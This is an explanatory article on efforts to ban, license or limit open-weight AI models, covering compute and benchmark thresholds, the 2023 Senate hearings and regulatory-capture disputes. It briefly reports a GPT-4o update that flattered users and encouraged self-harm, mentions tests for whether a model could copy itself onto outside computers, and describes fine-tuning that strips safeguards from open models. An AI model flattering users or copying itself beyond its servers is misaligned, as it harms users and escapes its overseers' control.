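# Efforts to criminalise or restrict open-source AI models, and the dispute over who drives them

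## What open-weight models are and how a law can restrict them

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers learned in training, so that anyone can download and run it. Examples include Meta's Llama, DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen. A closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude, stays on computers that its developer or a partner controls, and users reach it only through an app or a paid connection. Since 2023 legislators, governments, safety groups and some AI companies have proposed rules that would ban, license or limit open-weight models, and a few of these proposals include prison terms. Supporters of these rules argue that nobody can take back a dangerous capability after publication. Opponents accuse the sellers of closed models of using safety as a pretext to get rid of cheap rivals, and supporters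 reply that the campaign for openness also has commercial sponsors.

### What a developer publishes

A language model turns text into lists of numbers, multiplies them by other numbers called weights, and repeats the operation many times to predict the next word. Training sets the weights, which start as random numbers. The developer's computers feed in text, compare each prediction with the word that came next, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. Training stops after trillions of words, and the resulting file of weights is the core of the model. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (Howard, 2024) prints the start of that file for Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with about 70 billion weights: 0.0005, 0.0005, 0.0004, 0.0012. The program that runs the model is under 300 lines long.

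Fine-tuning is more training of the same kind, but it starts from finished weights instead of random ones and takes far less time. Howard's example is Dolphin, a version of Alibaba's Qwen 2 72B that took about 0.03% of the original training time to make. Qwen 2's answer on the status of Taiwan was that it had never been a country, whereas Dolphin's was that it is a sovereign state with a complex political status. Fine-tuning can remove Chinese censorship in a few hours, which a Western reader may well welcome, but it can also remove a model's refusal to help with a crime.

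In political debate, "open source" usually means no more than "open-weight". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, calls an AI system open source only if anyone may use, study, modify and share it for any purpose. The developer must also release the weights, the full training and running code, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Hardly any prominent model qualifies. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the required information about its data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 specialists from over 30 countries, adds that Meta's licence for Llama restricts what users may do. The exceptions come mostly from research groups, and *Open Language Models*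 (Lambert, 2026) names Ai2's OLMo and EleutherAI's Pythia. A statute that exempts "open-source" models therefore exempts nearly every downloadable model if the term is read loosely, but almost none of commercial importance if it is read strictly.

Some open-weight models fit on a personal device, but the large ones need specialised hardware, so many users go through a host, a company that runs the model on its own servers and sells access. Any firm with servers can be a host, and current ones include Amazon, Microsoft and specialists such as Together AI and Fireworks. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026), competition among hosts pushes prices towards the bare cost of computing, which is the main reason Chinese open models sell. "Host" can also mean a site that stores the files for download, such as Hugging Face or GitHub, and a law may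 target either kind.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. It requires only the stronger model's answers, so keeping that model's weights secret gives limited protection. The Manhattan Institute paper argues that fear of distillation is part of why the leading American laboratories keep even their older models closed.

### What changes once the weights are public

A developer cannot recall an open-weight model once others have downloaded it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same for gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it released that August,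 which had over three million downloads a month when the paper was written. Hugging Face can delete a file, which stops many casual users, but anyone with a copy can post it again. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a fix to open weights also works only where downstream developers choose to install it.

The developer also can no longer see what people do with the model. A closed provider can check who its customers are, monitor their requests for signs of misuse and close accounts. Nobody can do this for a model running on a stranger's machine, and researchers have little evidence from which to measure how far an open model has spread or what harm it has done. This privacy appeals to users with confidential data, who can run the model without sending that data to an outside company.

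Users can bypass or remove an open-weight model's safeguards. Some safeguards are filters outside the model that screen requests and answers, and a user who runs the model privately can leave them off. Others are refusals trained into the weights, which fine-tuning can remove, sometimes by accident, since even harmless training data can erode them. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable safeguards, and that modified open image models are the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. One promising defence is for developers to keep dangerous material out of the training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that this resists malicious fine-tuning about ten times better than defences added afterwards, though the model may lose some useful knowledge. Casper and colleagues still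 hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, and that the realistic aim is to make tampering laborious.

Lastly, no supplier can cut users off from an open-weight model they have downloaded. Users of two closed models lost access in June 2026. On 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order came in an unannounced letter, in a form that the Harvard Law Review identifies as an "is informed" requirement, by which officials notify one company that it needs a licence. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer in the world (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The next day the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to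 download, and Lawfare, a legal and national security publication, noted that it advertised the model as access without borders. Washington lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to extra safeguards, according to Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*. If a business runs GLM-5.2 on its own servers, a government cannot cut it off with such a letter, even after discovering something dangerous in the model.

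The danger of a given release depends on its marginal risk, which is the extra risk it adds beyond what closed models, the internet and other existing tools already allow.

### Open models in late 2026

The best open-weight models are Chinese, and they trail the best closed models by a few months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the delay by taking an open model's score on a common index and finding when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026 the leading open model was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337 against 368 for the overall leader, Claude Fable 5.2. A closed model had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures compare only public releases, and laboratories may have had stronger models in private for longer.

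The gap is wider in hacking, the ability that worries governments most. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) gives that lag for Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the top open model on the research group Epoch AI's cyber index. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute had put the lag at four to seven months in July. The quality and price of open models have attracted users. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 were open-weight by Mozilla's count, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. Any American restriction on open models would therefore now mostly affect Chinese ones, which was not so in 2023, when Llama led.

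### The forms of restriction

Legislators have a range of instruments. The table runs from the hardest to the softest.

| Form | What it does | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal prohibition | Makes it an offence to publish, import or use certain models | Anyone the offence names, possibly down to the individual user |
| Licence or approval before release | Forbids publication, or even training, until an agency consents | Developers |
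| Duties an open release cannot meet | Allows release on a condition such as remote shutdown of every copy | Developers, but only those who publish weights feel the difference |
| Liability for others' misuse | Lets victims or the state sue over harm that a third party did with the model | Developers, and sometimes hosts or those who fine-tune |
| Export and import controls | Bars transfers to or from particular countries, companies or persons | Exporters, importers and firms that deal with a listed developer |
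| Procurement bans | Keep certain models out of government work | Public agencies, often their contractors |
| Official warnings | Advise against a model, without penalty | Nobody in law, though cautious companies tend to comply |

The ranking is by legal force, which can differ a good deal from practical effect. A licence that the agency grants in a week is a nuisance, but a condition that no open release can satisfy is a de facto ban, even if the statute never mentions open models. An example would be a duty to shut down every copy of a model on command. The owner of a closed model could comply by turning off its own servers, while the publisher of an open one would have to reach every computer that holds a copy. SB 1047, a Californian bill of 2024, told developers of covered models to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before training began, but an amendment of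 the same year confined "full shutdown" to models and derivatives in the developer's own custody or control. The duty therefore didn't extend to copies that other people had downloaded, so that clause was not a de facto ban. Howard thought the bill's definitions were so loose that it might cover almost no large models, but that if it did cover them, it would block large open models entirely. He also observed that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released few or no significant weights, so a law aimed at release would affect them little. They would gain from such a law, but that doesn't show who wrote it, since a drafter who had only ever used closed models could impose an impossible duty on open ones by oversight.

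Liability can work in a similar way. A closed provider that faces lawsuits over misuse can tighten its monitoring and expel abusive customers. An open developer can do neither once it has published the model, so it has few ways to limit its exposure. Whether that amounts to a de facto ban depends on the size of the damages and on the defences the law allows, such as having taken reasonable care.

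Licensing raises a constitutional problem in the United States, where the First Amendment makes it hard for the government to require people to get permission before publishing. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it an open question whether courts will treat weights as speech, but recommends that any licensing scheme include First Amendment protections anyway.

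The effect of a rule also depends on whether it applies to future models or to those already published. A rule on future releases applies to the developer while the developer still has the only copy. A rule on published models can require Hugging Face to take down a model, a cloud company to stop serving it and a business to replace it, and it can punish a person who keeps using it, but it doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded. The two kinds of rule are easy to confuse, because a bill whose sponsors talk about the most powerful future systems may set its threshold low enough to cover models that millions of people already have on their computers.

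An American law against Chinese models mainly affects American hosts, businesses and users, because developers in Hangzhou or Beijing are mostly beyond the reach of American courts. Khawam concludes that export controls can still have some effect on open weights, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints. Howard would not restrict release at all. He proposes regulating deployment, meaning the running of a model inside a system that affects people, because he argues that weights in a file do nothing by themselves and that harms such as theft and fraud are already crimes. This would work well for a bank or a hospital, which can be inspected, but much less well for someone who fine-tunes a model for crime on private hardware, where no inspector would see it. The disagreement depends on how much harm each side expects. Punishing the offender afterwards may be enough if the worst case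 is fraud, but advocates of release rules say it would be far too late if the worst case is a biological weapon.

### Compute thresholds and benchmark thresholds

Nobody proposes to license a student's homework project, so most bills need a line between the models they cover and those they leave alone. A compute threshold draws it by the number of arithmetic operations used in training, which specialists abbreviate as FLOP. A common estimate multiplies the number of weights by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, and then by six, since each weight takes part in roughly six operations per token. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model had 405 billion weights and saw about 15.6 trillion tokens:

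6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

That model was therefore above a threshold of 10²⁵ but below one of 10²⁶. The Biden administration chose the higher figure for an export rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration abandoned that May. According to *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, 10²⁶ was roughly double the training compute of the most advanced models of the time. The rule also exempted any model whose weights were already "published", which in export law means available to the public without limits on passing them on. Open models were therefore exempt whatever the threshold. The essay concludes that this and other exemptions left the rule largely symbolic.

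Counting operations is useful because a developer can do it before training starts. But the count measures how expensive a model is to train, which is only a proxy for how dangerous it is. As methods improve, a later model can do more with fewer operations and fall below a threshold that covered a weaker predecessor. Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour completely while adding almost nothing to the total, so a drafter has to decide whether a modified model's count includes the operations used to train the original.

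A law can also set its threshold by benchmark score instead of training compute. The best-known candidate is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2020. It has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine, with four options each, so guessing earns 25%. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 44% in 2020 and GPT-4 about 86% in 2023. At the start of 2023, a law covering every model above, say, 70% would have applied to a handful of very large systems. By April 2024 Microsoft had released Phi-3-mini, a model small enough to run on a phone, which scored 69%. As the technology improves, a fixed score therefore covers more and more ordinary models, whereas a fixed compute threshold can miss capable ones. Developers also learn the score only after paying for the training, the result varies with how the tester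 presents the questions, and a high score in law or medicine is weak evidence that a model could help someone build a weapon.

### Regulatory capture, Baptists and bootleggers

Opponents of these rules often invoke the economic idea of regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them to their own benefit. Its classic source is George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), although the article never uses the phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Stigler's thesis was that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and serves mainly its interests. He explained that a firm might prefer a rule to a subsidy because a subsidy attracts newcomers who share it, while a barrier to entry keeps them out. He predicted that every industry with enough political power would try to control entry.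 Industries would also ask the state to hold back substitutes for their product and promote the goods that people buy along with it, as in his example of butter producers, who want less margarine and more bread.

A free AI model competes with a closed model of similar quality, as margarine competes with butter. But free models complement the business of a company that makes its money from chips, cloud servers or advertising, as bread complements butter, so that company has a commercial reason to campaign for openness.

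Stigler backed his claims about motives with evidence from the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s, when railways were losing short-haul freight to the road. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds for a lorry that served a single railway station, but only 7,000 for one that served two or more and so competed with the train. Across the states, limits were looser where rail hauls were long and lorries therefore less of a threat, where farmers owned many lorries, and where the roads were good. These three factors explained about half of the variation in limits for four-wheeled lorries. The last factor reflects a clear public interest in not damaging the roads, so even Stigler's own example mixes private advantage with public purpose.

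A contributor to ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago centre named after Stigler, flatly rejected his generalisation. The contributor argued that industry does not, as a rule, acquire regulation, and that it nearly always matters a great deal whether regulators believe a rule will do good. On this view, researchers should study what information reaches regulators and why they believe it. This is a useful amendment for AI policy, because few legislators can judge the technical claims themselves and they need others to brief them.

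In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, offered a theory of how sincere campaigners and people seeking profit come to support the same law. His example was laws that close bars and liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists lobby for these laws because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because the closures remove legal competition for a day. The two groups need not conspire or even speak. The Baptists give politicians a reason they can repeat in public, and the bootleggers profit. Yandle thought such arrangements were most successful where the public has a real and widespread concern. In the case of open models, safety advocates would be the Baptists, and incumbents, the established sellers of closed models, would be the bootleggers. Whether they fit these roles has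 to be judged for each bill by looking at who drafted it, who lobbied for it and who paid. An incumbent that opposes a bill does not fit the bootlegger role well.

Even if some of a rule's backers stand to profit from it, the rule isn't necessarily bad. The economist Sam Peltzman gives the example of drug approval in his assessment of Stigler, which appears in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Proving that a medicine is safe and effective is expensive, which favours large established companies over small ones, but the requirement may still do good on balance. The 2010 US banking reforms were meant to make banks safer, and they also drove many small banks out of business. A licensing rule for AI could likewise prevent a disaster while enriching Anthropic or OpenAI. It could also end useful research without preventing any harm, even if all its backers were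 selfless.

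## The 2023 licensing proposals and the first accusations of regulatory capture

American policymakers began to debate licensing seriously on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a Senate judiciary subcommittee. OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than six months earlier. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to plead for regulation.

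### What Altman asked for

In his opening statement, Altman suggested that the government consider licensing and testing requirements for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capabilities (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). When Senator John Kennedy pressed him for specifics, Altman said he wanted a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale and could take the licence away. Each model would have to pass safety tests before deployment, such as a test of whether it could copy itself onto outside computers, and independent auditors would check the results. Senator Lindsey Graham compared this to licensing a nuclear power plant, and Altman agreed that AI tools should need a licence. Christina Montgomery of IBM did not want a new agency and preferred rules for particular uses of AI.

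Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the threshold for licensing would be. Altman replied that a compute threshold would be the easiest to write, but he would prefer one based on capabilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. He said start-ups, independent researchers and open-source developers below the threshold could continue under a lighter framework. He told Senator Peter Welch that the pressure "should be on us, it should be on Google", but added that smaller models could also cause great harm and that their developers would still have to follow some rules. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted the licence for future systems approaching artificial general intelligence, not for the models of 2023.

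This testimony included no request to ban open models, but Altman's exemption covered them only below a capability threshold. An open model that reached the threshold would need a licence, and an agency worried about misuse would have good reason to refuse one, because a released open model cannot be recalled. Open models are now only months behind, so they would reach any fixed threshold soon after OpenAI's models did.

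Critics could also cite Altman's answer to Senator Cory Booker, who asked whether it was dangerous for a few companies to control the technology. Altman said this had dangers but also benefits, because the authorities would have fewer developers to watch. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, was the first person at the hearing to raise regulatory capture. He warned of rules so burdensome that "only the big players can do it", though he himself wanted a safety review before AI systems were widely released.

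### The senators' letter and framework

The subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, turned to open models three weeks later. Meta had released its language model LLaMA to approved researchers in February, and within days the full model was on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. On 6 June the senators wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive (U.S. Senate, 2023). They conceded that open models help researchers find flaws and keep a few corporations from dominating the field, but objected that Meta seemed to have hardly assessed the risks. They noted that LLaMA wrote a note from a fake son begging for money, which ChatGPT refused to do. This is weak evidence of marginal risk, since a swindler can write such a note unaided. Their better argument was that Meta could no longer recall LLaMA.

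The senators asked Meta whether it had considered offering access through a controlled connection instead, and whether it thought some models were too capable or too large to publish. They also pointed out that Meta's chief AI scientist had called open models key to the company's commercial success. The letter had no legal force, but VentureBeat reported that experts saw it as a threat to the open-source community. Meta still released Llama 2 in July, under a licence that allowed most commercial use.

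In September Blumenthal and Hawley published a short outline for a law, which AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023) reproduces. Companies developing "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" would register with an independent oversight body. To get a licence they would need programmes for managing risk, testing before deployment, governing data and reporting incidents. This went further than Altman's plan because it covered GPT-4, which was already on the market. The outline does not mention open models, and an open developer could meet most of these conditions, so the licence was not obviously a de facto ban. A separate clause may have mattered more for open models, because it called for legal limits on transferring advanced models to China, Russia and other adversaries, which could also download any openly released model.

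The senators had also heard the warning about regulatory capture and proposed strict conflict-of-interest rules for the oversight body's staff. According to Inside Privacy, Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal ready by the end of the year.

### The argument in *Frontier AI Regulation*

The fullest case for licensing appeared in July 2023 in *Frontier AI Regulation*, which addressed highly capable general models that might threaten public safety. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) saw three difficulties: dangerous abilities can appear without warning, users find ways around safeguards, and models spread quickly through open release, theft or imitation. One of their examples was LLaMA, which reached the open internet a week after its release to approved researchers. They recommended that governments help to set safety standards, require developers to register and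 report, and find some means of enforcement. Licensing was the most demanding means they considered. They would reserve it for the riskiest activities, and they thought that applying it to the systems of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the danger.

The paper called open release an important public good, but advised against publishing models with potentially dangerous capabilities until developers could show that safe deployment was feasible. Its detailed plan was stricter on open models than this advice suggests. It sorted models into four levels of risk. At the second level, testers have found no severe risk but remain notably uncertain. The paper suggested that it may be right to restrict the transfer of these models' weights to high-risk parties and to monitor the models for perhaps 12 months. Posting weights publicly gives them to everyone, including high-risk parties,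 so an open developer would have to wait out that period even if nobody had found anything wrong.

Eight of the paper's 24 authors listed an affiliation with an AI company or its research arm: four with OpenAI, two with Google DeepMind, one with Microsoft and one with Cohere For AI. A ninth had worked on the paper as a contractor for OpenAI. The rest came from universities, a law firm and policy institutes such as the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Three of the six lead authors were OpenAI or DeepMind staff, though the paper notes that authorship did not imply an employer's endorsement. The paper also warned that licensing could concentrate power in the licensed companies and that industry expertise could bias the rules. Its proposed remedies included subsidies for small developers and cooling-off periods for officials who leave to join the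 firms they regulated.

### The accusations

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had already attacked such plans in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He borrowed Yandle's Baptists and bootleggers but used Prohibition as the example instead of Sunday closing, and Fortune (2023) reported that he expanded on the parallel in an interview on his firm's podcast. In his version, the Baptists were people who sincerely feared AI, and the bootleggers were chief executives who would earn more if regulation protected a few approved vendors from start-ups and open source. The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?* quotes his demand that big companies not be allowed to form a "government-protect[ed] cartel" based on incorrect claims about risk.

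Andreessen added that anyone who draws a salary or grant for spreading alarm about AI is probably a bootlegger too. That stretches the analogy too far, because a paid temperance preacher was not a bootlegger. Andreessen's own interests were mixed. His firm backed AI start-ups that licensing might have burdened, and he sat on Meta's board, but the firm had also bought shares in OpenAI that spring.

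Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, made the charge more plainly that October. SiliconANGLE (2023) quotes him calling AI licensing a "colossally dumb idea" that would crush innovation. He told *The Australian Financial Review* that large companies that would rather not compete with open source were creating fear of human extinction. He named no one in the remarks quoted by the press, though Business Insider (2023) thought they seemed aimed at Altman and at Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. In a statement to a Senate forum, Ng argued that large companies wanted rules that would "pull up the ladder" behind them. He also acknowledged that some of the people promoting these fears were sincere, and said that non-profits had a financial incentive to conjure up dangers. Ng himself ran a fund that built AI start-ups, which stood to lose from such rules if his argument was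 right.

Yann LeCun was the Meta scientist whom the senators had cited on the commercial value of openness. In a post on X at the end of October, he accused Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of massive corporate lobbying and of attempting to capture the regulation of AI. He told Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigned for AI safety, that Tegmark and the researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were giving ammunition to people who wanted to ban open research.

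In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard raised an objection that did not depend on anyone's motives. He argued that the maker of a general-purpose model, like the maker of a computer or a pen, cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse it. A regulator who insisted on that guarantee would have to limit the public to a restricted service, while staff at a few companies kept access to the full model. If AI became as powerful as the regulators feared, those companies would have an enormous advantage over everyone else, including governments. Rivals and criminals would then steal the weights or train their own, at a cost that Howard put at about $100 million, and stopping them would require surveillance of computers everywhere. Howard already preferred rules on the use of AI to rules on its release, and he wanted mandatory disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive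 infrastructure.

Howard considered two futures. In one, AI hits a limit and licensing is merely unnecessary. In the other, AI becomes the most powerful technology in history and licensing puts a few firms in control of it. He left out the middle case that most worried supporters of licensing, in which a model could help a small group make a pathogen but was nowhere near capable of making its owner stronger than a state. In that case, the concentration of power would be tolerable, but releasing the model openly might not be.

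Howard also noted that *Frontier AI Regulation* had many authors with ties to OpenAI and Google or to organisations funded by the companies' investors. Yet two of them, Markus Anderljung and OpenAI's Jade Leung, had agreed to the critical review that became his essay, and they gave him drafts of the paper before publication. Another author, Yonadav Shavit, helped him strengthen his criticism. That cooperation would be odd if they were trying to create a cartel without the public noticing. Howard had a stake too, since he taught people to use open AI tools and co-founded a company, Answer.AI, that December.

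Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, published a joint statement on 31 October, just before governments met for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. Ng, LeCun and Howard signed it. The signatories admitted that open models carry risks, but called the idea that only tight proprietary control could prevent large-scale harm "naive at best, dangerous at worst". They added that hasty regulation can concentrate power, but did not accuse any company of bad faith. Mozilla had founded a start-up earlier that year to build open-source AI.

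### The replies

Altman answered the charge on Twitter within days of his testimony. He wrote that regulatory capture was bad, that rules should apply only above a capability threshold, and that open-source models and small start-ups were obviously important. Hassabis told CNBC that he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments, and that governments should begin discussing how to regulate superintelligent AI well before the dangers arrived.

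Hinton replied to Ng that his own departure from Google did not fit the idea of a plot by big technology companies. He had left in May so that he could speak freely about the threat. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, which he published that October with Bengio and a group made up mostly of academics, urged governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable future models.

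People outside the laboratories had said much the same. The head of CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, told a House committee in June that the country might need an agency to license AI software. Jason Matheny, who ran the think tank RAND, was blunter than any company; Anderljung and colleagues quote him saying that models above a certain size and capability "can't be freely shared around the world". They also cite polls from 2022 and 2023 in which 52% and 70% of Americans supported government approval of some AI systems before release. Even if the companies backed licensing out of self-interest, many others supported it on principle, and at least some of them had reached that view independently.

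### The charge against the record

Ng's claim that companies manufactured the fear of extinction to escape open competition is the weakest part of the case. At the May hearing, Blumenthal quoted Altman as having written that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Altman wrote that in early 2015, before OpenAI existed and when he had no model to protect. The large technology companies also disagreed about the danger. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, dismissed questions about extinction in an interview with *Wired* that June.

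The claim that incumbents wanted licensing is better supported, but they were divided. OpenAI publicly called for licensing, and Microsoft proposed it nine days after the hearing. Google told the Commerce Department in June that it preferred existing regulators to a new "Department of AI", which was close to IBM's position. OpenAI could have afforded a licence far more easily than a start-up could, which gives it a motive but doesn't prove that this was why it supported licensing.

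It is harder to establish what the companies sought in private, because American lobbying disclosures list sums and subjects but seldom include a company's position. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023. Meta, which favoured open models, reported about $19 million, though that covered all its lobbying of Congress. Documents from Brussels show that OpenAI sought lighter treatment for its own systems, which fits ordinary self-interest better than a plan to burden rivals with regulation.

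Congress passed no licensing law. The closest federal measure was President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report on very large training runs. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In May 2025, Altman returned to the Senate and warned against letting ill-considered regulation slow American AI, Fortune (2025) reported. When Senator Ted Cruz asked about a system of prior government approval, Altman said it would be disastrous. By then OpenAI faced much stronger open competitors than in 2023, including DeepSeek's R1, so it would have gained more from a barrier to open models. But an American licence would have bound OpenAI more tightly than DeepSeek, which is based in Hangzhou, and the Trump administration did not want to introduce licensing.

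## Safety groups' proposals that would have covered existing models

Altman had asked for a licence that would apply to future systems, and Anderljung and colleagues thought that licensing the models of 2023 could be excessive. Several non-profit safety groups wanted rules with much lower thresholds. In January 2024 the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn collected their proposals in an essay. 1a3orn argued that many groups had advocated bans that would have "criminalized" the release of models already public, and that even more groups had wanted to hold open models at about their current level. The essay rejected as false a claim then common among safety advocates, that almost nobody wanted to ban the open models already in use and that the groups had only a handful of future models in mind.

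1a3orn's essay compares these groups to environmentalists who harmed the environment by obstructing nuclear power. It does not accuse OpenAI or Google of being behind them. On this view, the groups' proposals would lead to a corporate monopoly unintentionally, which would make the groups Baptists in Yandle's sense, whether or not any bootleggers stood to gain. 1a3orn also acknowledged that some safety groups wanted no such bans. The groups that made the proposals had mostly addressed them to officials and legislative staff, which helps explain why the public might not have heard of them.

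### Which models the thresholds covered

Two models that anyone could download in January 2024 make a good test. Meta had released Llama 2 in July 2023, and its largest version had 70 billion weights and 2 trillion tokens of training text. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had followed in September with Falcon 180B, which had 180 billion weights and 3.5 trillion tokens. The usual estimate of training operations gives:

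Llama 2 70B: 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²³

Falcon 180B: 6 × (1.8 × 10¹¹) × (3.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴

On the multiple-choice test MMLU, Llama 2 70B scored 68.9% and Falcon about 70%. Some versions of Llama 2 fine-tuned by others scored above 70%.

| Who proposed it | Threshold | Llama 2 70B | Falcon 180B | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | 10²³ operations, 80 billion weights or 70% on MMLU | Covered by operations | Covered by operations and size | Duties that 1a3orn considered a de facto ban |
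| The Future Society | 10²³ operations or 68% on MMLU | Covered by both | Covered by both | De facto ban |
| Center for AI Policy, in an interview | 3 × 10²⁴ operations or 85% on MMLU | Not covered | Covered by operations | Ban on open release |
| PauseAI | For example, 1 billion weights | Covered | Covered | Approval before training |
| SaferAI's chief executive | "Somewhere around Llama-1" | Slightly above the line | Well above the line | Stated opinion |

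The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit best known for a one-sentence public statement on the risk of extinction from AI, sent its proposed rules to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US agency that was collecting comments on AI accountability. A model counted as a "powerful AI system" if it reached any one of three thresholds, one of which was 10²³ operations in training. The Center described this as roughly what GPT-3 had needed, but GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which comes to about 3.2 × 10²³ operations, or about three times the threshold. The threshold would have covered even the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2, which needed about 1.6 × 10²³. The Center also intended to adjust the figure as training methods improved, which, as 1a3orn pointed out, meant lowering it.

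The Center wrote that its proposals would "only regulate a small fraction of the overall AI development ecosystem". That may have been true of the developers who trained large models from scratch, but not of the people who depended on those developers, because Llama 2 had thousands of fine-tuned versions, many made by safety researchers.

Comments to the agency were due in June 2023, a month before Meta released Llama 2. The Center cannot have set out to ban that model, although its rules would have blocked the release if they had been in force. But the original LLaMA had already leaked and was circulating. Training its 65 billion weights on 1.4 trillion tokens took about 5.5 × 10²³ operations, well over the threshold. 1a3orn quoted nothing from the Center about recalling copies or prosecuting anyone.

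The Future Society, a think tank that advises officials in Europe and the United States, proposed the clearest de facto ban of the group. *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* would have required providers of middle-tier models to monitor them continuously and to be able to "retract already deployed models". A company that has published its weights can do neither. This was also the only one of the proposals to deal expressly with copies already in use, though the duty would have fallen on the developer. The think tank described Meta's release of Llama as a "particularly egregious case of misuse". It also objected to a standard clause in the Apache licence, which covers much of the world's free software, that disclaims any guarantee that the software is fit for a purpose.

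The Future Society's 68% score threshold would soon have covered much smaller models. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, which is small enough to run on a phone, took about 7.5 × 10²² operations to train. That was below the compute threshold, but its score was just high enough for the proposal to cover it. Microsoft would have needed a way to retract the model from every phone it was on.

The Center for AI Policy was a lobbying group in Washington, separate from the Center for AI Safety. The rules it first announced in 2023 would have put Llama 2, which was already public, under a new agency. In a later interview, the group said it was trying to regulate more precisely and gave the higher thresholds in the table. Llama 2 was at less than a third of the new limit, but Falcon exceeded it by about a quarter. No open model had yet reached the threshold of 85% on MMLU, which would have kept open models just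 below GPT-4. 1a3orn thought an open model would probably reach it during 2024, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B did so that July.

The remaining proposals were less developed. Before Meta released Llama 2, Jeffrey Ladish, who runs Palisade Research, a group that demonstrates dangerous AI behaviour to policymakers, wrote that "we can prevent the release of a LLaMA 2" and that the government needed to act quickly. He thought the model was more likely to do over a billion dollars of damage than under a million. Nobody has documented harm on that scale from Llama 2, though such harm is hard to measure. PauseAI, a protest movement, wanted to require approval for training runs above a certain size and suggested a threshold of a billion weights, which OpenAI's GPT-2 had exceeded in 2019. StopAI, a campaign advised by the AI company Conjecture, wanted to end all AI trained with more than 10²³ operations.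 Both groups' rules would have applied to closed developers too.

1a3orn was right that several groups had proposed rules covering models already in public use. But "criminalized" was too strong a word for what the essay quotes. Most of the proposals it describes would have imposed duties or required approval, and it quotes no prison term from any of them. The proposals also differed in seriousness. A formal submission to a federal agency is an attempt to influence the law, while the remark by SaferAI's chief executive was one person's opinion about where to stop.

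A threshold of 10²³ covered models that hardly anyone thought dangerous. A common reply in forum arguments of the time was that nobody serious considered current models dangerous, and that defenders of open source kept confusing them with future frontier models. This may well describe what safety advocates believed, but a company has to obey a rule's threshold whatever concern lay behind it.

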